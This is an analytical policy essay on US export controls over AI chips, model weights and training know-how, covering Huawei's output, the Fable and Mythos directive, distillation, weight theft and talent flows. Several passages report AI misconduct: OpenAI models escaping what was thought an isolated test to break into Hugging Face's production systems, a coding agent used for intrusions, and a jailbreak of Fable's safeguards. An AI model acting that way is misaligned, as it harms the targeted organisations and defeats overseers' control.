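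Analysts also disagree about how good the chips are. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200, while Epoch AI rates the 950 at half the performance of an H100. The 950 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, roughly as many as the H100 does on 8-bit numbers, which require more computation. The TPP formula adjusts for this difference, so Epoch AI's rating is fairer for general use. For the older 910C, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites DeepSeek researchers who measured it at 60% of an H100's performance, below its rating on paper.

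The newest evidence on memory is mixed. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. But Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. A day after Downing's article, Sky News Arabia reported that the company was about to present a design that could in theory beat Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products, though a good design does not show that a factory can make millions of stacks.

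Huawei also has to share supplies with Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon needs SMIC wafers and scarce memory too. China's total output is somewhat larger than Huawei's, but the two companies' targets cannot simply be added together.

### The gap to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei that year, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would be 9 times Huawei's, up from 2.7 times, because its chips would improve faster. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

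Smuggling more HBM would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and Huawei would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei is responding by connecting more chips. Its next system links up to 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. This could work well for some tasks, but data crossing such a large system has to share crowded links, and the system uses a lot of power. An earlier Huawei system with 384 chips draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable one from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with the company's engineers on hand, but it could not complete a run and went back to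 Nvidia.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may ship in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now. The increase matters a great deal if the controls are meant to keep China below some fixed level of ability.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls. The government published a national plan for the industry in 2014 and set up a large investment fund the same year. Its Made in China 2025 programme, announced in 2015, aimed to make 70% of core components and materials at home within ten years. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. By July 2022, three months before the first general controls on AI chips, TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC.

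So the controls did not create the goal, but they may have brought it closer, as research on Chinese companies by Clayton and colleagues suggests. If so, they did it mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The market research firm TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware, expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. These customers find faults in Huawei's software that its engineers can then fix, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

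In *China's chip push gains momentum*, Ma (2026) argues that China is succeeding, citing new memory chips and Huawei's decision to bring its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. These are real advances, but the article appeared in the *Global Times*, which is owned by the Communist Party and is unlikely to report delays.

For now, Huawei has enough demand for the chips it can make. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive. A company that can raise prices that much is probably selling everything it makes. If so, letting Nvidia sell more H200s in China would do little to reduce Huawei's output in 2026. But it could weaken the case for investing in new factories and draw away customers who help improve Huawei's software.

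The effect also depends on which products a government controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei a protected market, while controls on lithography machines and memory limit how much of that market it can supply. From October 2022 to December 2024, the United States barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to China but still allowed exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies stockpiled.

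## Can model weights be controlled?

A developer that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model can still use one that somebody else has trained if it can get the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours.

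Unlike a smuggled server, a file of model weights can be copied again at almost no cost by anyone who receives it, so a single leak defeats the control for good. The risk therefore grows with the number of places that hold a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each data centre storing the weights has a 2% chance per year of losing them to a thief. With one data centre the yearly risk of a leak is 2%, with ten it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and with fifty it is about 64%.

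Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.4-terabyte model needs at least 18 of them, or three of the eight-chip servers that smugglers sell. That is enough for a small team of government hackers. Serving a hundred million customers would take far more, so chip controls limit what a country can do with a leaked model. The country also gets only that model, which its developer will probably surpass within a year.

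### Classification 4E091

Entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of ability, and it did not control models trained with less because their weights were already stored around the world. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and if that is right, the entry would not have covered even that model.

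Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial for all but 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany. The entry also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a French company that used Nvidia chips could need an American licence to export its own model. But BIS exempted the foreign employees of American and partner-country companies, and it placed no new limits on using a model over the internet.

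Open-weight models were exempt too. BIS knew of none trained with 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A Chinese company could therefore have exempted closed American models from the licence requirement by publishing the weights of a more capable model.

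BIS never enforced the entry, but it stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. By the time BIS removed it, Commerce had found another way to control a model.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. A researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards against misuse. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's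 most powerful AI*, 2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

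The two sides described the danger differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also conceded that no developer could yet rule out jailbreaks completely. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that would help an outsider decide who was right.

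On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

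Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government closer cooperation, including pre-release access to models, according to the trade publication GovConWire. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

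The letter worked faster and more completely than any chip control has. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, but a model kept on servers its developer owns or rents has one. Anthropic could turn off every copy customers were using. If the weights had already been on hard drives in several countries, the same letter would have achieved very little.

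Still, the control was complete only because Anthropic shut out its American customers as well. A rule that really applied only to foreigners would depend on identity checks, and a foreign buyer could look for an American willing to open an account.

It also hurt allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users there lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that such countries keep open-weight models as a hedge, though they consider this politically risky. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so each time Washington uses this power, it gives allies a reason to turn to suppliers whose models it cannot shut off.

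### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export control law clearly applies to sending someone the weights. But a customer who asks Fable a question receives only text, and the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control limited to the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any of its customers.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence power against every foreigner.

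In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. In this argument, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. If a jailbreak might give foreigners the means to attack computer systems, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

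That explains why officials might want the power, but Commerce also has to show that access counts as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will rely on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Commerce would argue that if a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of Fable by questioning it, giving the laboratory access amounts to handing over the technology.

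BIS's earlier rules and opinions count against this. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers controlled, just as the chance of reconstruction does not make object code controlled.

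The comparison is imperfect because distillation is now routine, while reconstructing source code is slow and difficult. Even so, Commerce's likely argument applies much better to a laboratory that sends millions of questions than to a translator in Toronto who sends ten a day. It might justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor basis for banning all foreign users.

Commerce could instead argue that some of the answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help make. Under this theory, Anthropic could also have complied by blocking particular answers.

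BIS's opinions on cloud computing are a further difficulty, as is the House's vote in January to give BIS explicit power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent, but the question will return if Commerce sends another such letter.

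### Distillation

Distillation gets around controls on model weights because it doesn't require access to the weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, shows how much ability can transfer when one model is trained on another's output. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller models on them. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for the same base model trained by trial and error instead. An outsider copying an American company's model would probably gain less from each answer, because DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written reasoning, which American companies usually hide or summarise.

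A developer that distills a model does not learn its weights, design or training methods. The new model improves mainly at the kinds of task covered by the questions put to the original. The developer also needs a decent base model and the chips to train it further, and must collect new answers whenever a better model comes out. Distillation is therefore much more useful for keeping up with the leading developers than for overtaking them.

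It is also cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000. A developer can spread the questions over many accounts so that none looks unusual. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Closing one such account accomplishes little unless it leads investigators to whoever controls the rest.

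On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. A breach of those terms is a matter between a company and its customer, and a company in California may struggle to enforce a contract against someone in Hangzhou who signed up under a false name.

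Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July. In the same article, an unnamed American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

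Each side has an interest in its own account, since the official's account supports tighter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit. DeepSeek's experiment is consistent with both. Training on R1's answers greatly improved the smaller model, but that model was already good enough to learn from them. The second account seems somewhat more likely, because distillation cannot supply the base model or the chips.

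### Theft

Thieves bypass export licensing, so a control on weights can reduce theft only indirectly, for example by restricting where companies store the weights and requiring them to keep the weights secure. BIS attached such security conditions to some exports under 4E091, but the conditions ended when the entry was removed.

The best-known leaks came from outsiders whom the developers had allowed to use the weights, so nobody had to break into the developers' systems. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

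More recent incidents have involved the developers themselves. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). That month the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, said the intrusion exposed no weights, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

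These cases suggest that model weights are harder to reach than a company's email. But the assurances come from the companies, which have reason to play down breaches and may not know about all of them.

AI is also reducing the human work needed for break-ins. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI thought was an isolated test.

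The most detailed public assessment of weight security is still *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 methods of attack and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, and they concluded that reaching it would take far more investment. Some of their other recommendations are much easier, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Having fewer copies reduces the chances of theft, as in the example of the fifty data centres.

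However, secure storage conflicts with selling AI. Developers want copies of their models in data centres near their customers, and BIS accepted in 2025 that American companies might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

### Open release

When a developer releases model weights openly, anyone can have them, so nobody needs to steal them or set up thousands of false accounts. If the developer is Chinese, an American licence requirement can do little to prevent the release.

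In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which is already freely available. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network on its own, though the best closed models did so far more often. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A month earlier, Commerce had cut off Fable and Mythos out of concern about the same kind of ability.

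BIS was right to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, because a control on American weights can protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones, and only until an open model catches up. If open models are a year behind, a perfectly enforced control keeps each new capability out of other hands for about a year.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. Users who cannot get a model through a supervised service may run an open one on their own computers, where nobody monitors its use. Gomes notes that someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards in minutes using a few dozen training examples, but that closed models have the same weakness when their developers let customers train them further.

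The second point is correct but less important than it sounds. A company that hosts a closed model can notice what a customer is doing, close the account and repair the safeguards, but the developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. Gomes is more convincing about ordinary users, who may well move to an unsupervised model if the supervised one becomes too expensive or unreliable.

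Many American companies have already moved to Chinese open-weight models, mainly because of price. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

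They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That might protect some American systems, but it would not stop anyone else from using the models. They also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. Good American models could win back companies that now use Chinese ones, and might reassure allies who remember June 2026. But Chinese developers could download them on the day of release and build their own models from them.

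## Can training know-how be controlled?

A developer with plenty of chips still has to know how to train a large model on them. Some of that knowledge is in published papers, and some is in companies' unpublished code, designs and test results, which the law protects as trade secrets. The rest is tacit knowledge held by people who have managed large training runs. They can often tell, for example, whether a sudden jump in a model's errors will pass or requires stopping the run.

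| Know-how | Example | What US export law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | DeepSeek's paper on R1 | Almost nothing |
| Trade secrets | Unpublished training code, chip designs | Everything, but only some exports need a licence |
| Tacit knowledge | Judging when to stop a failing run | What people tell or show others, but not their skill or choice of employer |

### What the law covers

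Technology and software generally fall outside the export rules once anyone can get them without restriction. This exclusion, in *§ 734.7 Published* of the online federal regulations (eCFR), covers material released at open conferences, in libraries and on public websites. It also covers manuscripts their authors intend to publish, so a researcher in California may send a draft to a journal's reviewer in Beijing.

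Export rules still cover some encryption software and files for making guns by machine after they are published. BIS could presumably extend the rules to published AI training methods too, but it would face the free-speech objection that Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules in the 1990s.

Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which applies when researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. According to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information without ending the exclusion. But results that a company decides to keep to itself can come under the export rules. BIS also says the Entity List's licence requirements do not apply to collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American professor could therefore develop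 a training method with a listed Chinese university, but would need a licence to send the university an H100 server.

Unpublished methods for training models have no entry of their own on the control list, and sharing them generally needs a licence only if the recipient is on the Entity List or the work serves a forbidden use, such as military intelligence. Technology for making advanced chips, by contrast, is on the list. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 requirements for five more countries cover the chips and related software and technology.

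The rules cover spoken explanations as well as documents, but officials could hardly monitor every conversation in a research office. They can restrict some kinds of work more directly. Since October 2022, BIS has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they bring no American technology. BIS has no similar general rule for Americans who help Chinese companies train models.

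### Published methods

American developers have become secretive mainly for their own reasons. No export rule required OpenAI to leave GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on the model. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Chinese developers have published much more. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives the number of chips (2,048 Nvidia H800s), the amount of text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the total chip time (2.788 million hours). It explains how the engineers did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and kept the chips computing while data moved between them. The R1 paper also describes two approaches that failed, which may save competitors from repeating them.

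Training methods can spread quickly between the United States and China, in both directions. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published Muon, a new way of turning a model's errors into changes to its weights. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot had modified Muon and used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot published its changes too, so American companies can use them.

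Secrecy did not protect OpenAI's methods for much longer. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1 and its training method about four months later. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Both examples are prominent cases in which competitors succeeded, though, and methods that competitors never discover are much harder to count.

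By slowing the spread of better training methods, a government could increase the computing power that developers without them need. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is g, a developer whose methods are t years out of date needs g^t times as much computing power. A six-month delay would therefore multiply the requirement by 1.7 (3^0.5) to 7.7 (60^0.5).

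The upper figure would be as bad for a developer as losing seven-eighths of its chips. But no export control could delay every method by six months, because other researchers rediscover some of them and Chinese laboratories publish their own.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI trade secrets. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors later raised the count to more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

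While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai. He promoted it as able to replicate Google's AI infrastructure in China, and MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, gave it seed money in return for a stake, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence "merely suggested" an intent to make money off the Chinese government. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer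 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

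Export controls played no visible part in this case, and none of the 14 counts was for an export violation. The indictment came in March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads, which left plenty of time to copy the files.

It is less clear how useful the files were to Zhisuan. Many of them were about chips that Google had designed for its own use and did not sell, so Zhisuan, a start-up in Shanghai, could not simply buy the hardware and follow the instructions. As reported, the prosecution's evidence about Zhisuan covered its plans and its pitches to investors.

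In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. The sanctions may deter venture capital firms, which have other companies to protect, more than start-ups built around stolen files, which have little else to lose.

Other cases also involve insiders. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three engineers took secrets from Google and other companies and transferred confidential data to places including Iran. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge ordered the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room to stay in custody after prosecutors cited ties to Saudi Arabia.

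Even inside the United States, companies find it hard to prove that a competitor has benefited from a departing employee's secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to new jobs there. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case for good in June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one engineer to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. An American company suing a competitor in Hangzhou would probably have even more trouble getting evidence.

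### Where researchers train and work

Engineers who change jobs may legally take their general skills with them. California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field.

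| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China was therefore already training far more of these researchers than the United States was, and employing a growing share of them. Conference papers are only a rough guide to who can run a large training project, because the companies with the most experience publish little about how they do it.

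In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford examined the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Tighter American rules on foreign staff and students would not have directly affected those who had never left China.

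Some very experienced researchers move to China. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. But most seem to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

China has also tried to stop know-how from leaving. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such limits may protect a company's secrets, but they also cut its researchers off from colleagues abroad and could discourage Chinese researchers in California from returning home.

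### How much does experience matter?

A lack of tacit knowledge could delay a state's weapons programme for years, but the delay in AI looks shorter. DeepSeek began in 2023 and released V3 in December 2024, though it grew out of a hedge fund that already had engineers and a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. xAI, also founded in 2023, released a model close to the frontier in February 2025, after hiring people from OpenAI and Google.

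AI developers can also learn from failure more easily than weapons engineers. They can usually restart a failed training run from a saved copy of the model, while a broken centrifuge has to be rebuilt. Training V3 took about 57 days by the figures in DeepSeek's report, so the same cluster could repeat the whole run six times in a year. Engineers can also test most ideas on much smaller models first.

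The largest training runs are still difficult, and few companies have experience with them. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Engineers who have worked only on small clusters may never have had to keep a model training through such frequent interruptions.

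Meta's later troubles suggest that chips, money and some experience are not always enough to train a strong model. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, and the company then reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, evidently because it thought they would be very hard to replace. But Meta may have been paying partly for their knowledge of competitors' unpublished methods, so the offers do not measure the value of tacit knowledge alone.

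Chip controls can slow the growth of this experience, because engineers need large clusters to practise on. But a Chinese company that trains a model on a rented cluster in Malaysia also gains the experience, and keeps it even if the United States later cuts off the chips.

AI systems also write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research. Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective if AI could automate AI research. Some know-how would then be available to anyone with access to a strong enough model, so controlling it would largely mean controlling models.

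### What tighter control would cost

A government could go much further than the United States has. Barnett, discussing an international agreement to restrain AI development, suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. The scheme would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to take part, so it is a poor model for one country acting alone.

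The United States would lose a lot by driving researchers away. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, 38% of researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the Chinese-educated researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover, so a licence requirement would affect a smaller share than these figures suggest, and recent graduates would be affected most.

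BIS seems to have understood this in January 2025, when it exempted the foreign employees of American companies from its licence requirement for model weights. But Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 barred the company's own foreign staff from its newest models for two weeks. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to the weights, unlike ordinary use of a model, probably counts as receiving controlled technology. A lasting order of this kind would therefore have a stronger legal basis against the engineers who build the models than against customers, and it would do the most damage to the company's research.

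Suspicion can drive people away even without a licence requirement. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably account for some of the increase.

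The United States has made a serious mistake of this sort before. In 1950 it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. It then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. Qian left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Some of his rocket knowledge was out of date by then, but he could still train engineers and organise a large project.

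## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by some months. Chinese companies can use about a fifth as much computing power as five large American technology companies own. In 2026, their best models have mostly trailed the best American ones by four to eight months. The controls' share of either gap is much harder to show, because Chinese companies also had less money for chips and their own government has blocked some purchases.

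### Computing power from every source

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk added up the AI chips that Chinese companies owned or could rent.

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 2020 to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | Mostly since 2024 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
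| Chips rented abroad | Early 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By this measure, about half of the lawful imports are H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, so it undervalues the H20, whose fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

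A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated the computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader then pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the table's first three rows.

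Epoch AI's figures are also consistent with these. It says the publicly alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported lawfully or made itself. That implies a lawful and domestic supply of about 1.2 million, a little below ChinaTalk's 1.36 million. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to 1.86 million, of which 35% is smuggled. The smuggled share would be 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

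The United States has far more computing power than China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is about 14 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and five times what Chinese companies could use. Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The comparison counts some chips on both sides, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to their owners, while ChinaTalk's rental estimate includes a cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and Oracle. Counting chips by location avoids this. Customs records suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips.

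China's chips are also less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have the computing power of more than a million H100s, which exceeds that of all the chips China had made itself by ChinaTalk's count.

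### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months.

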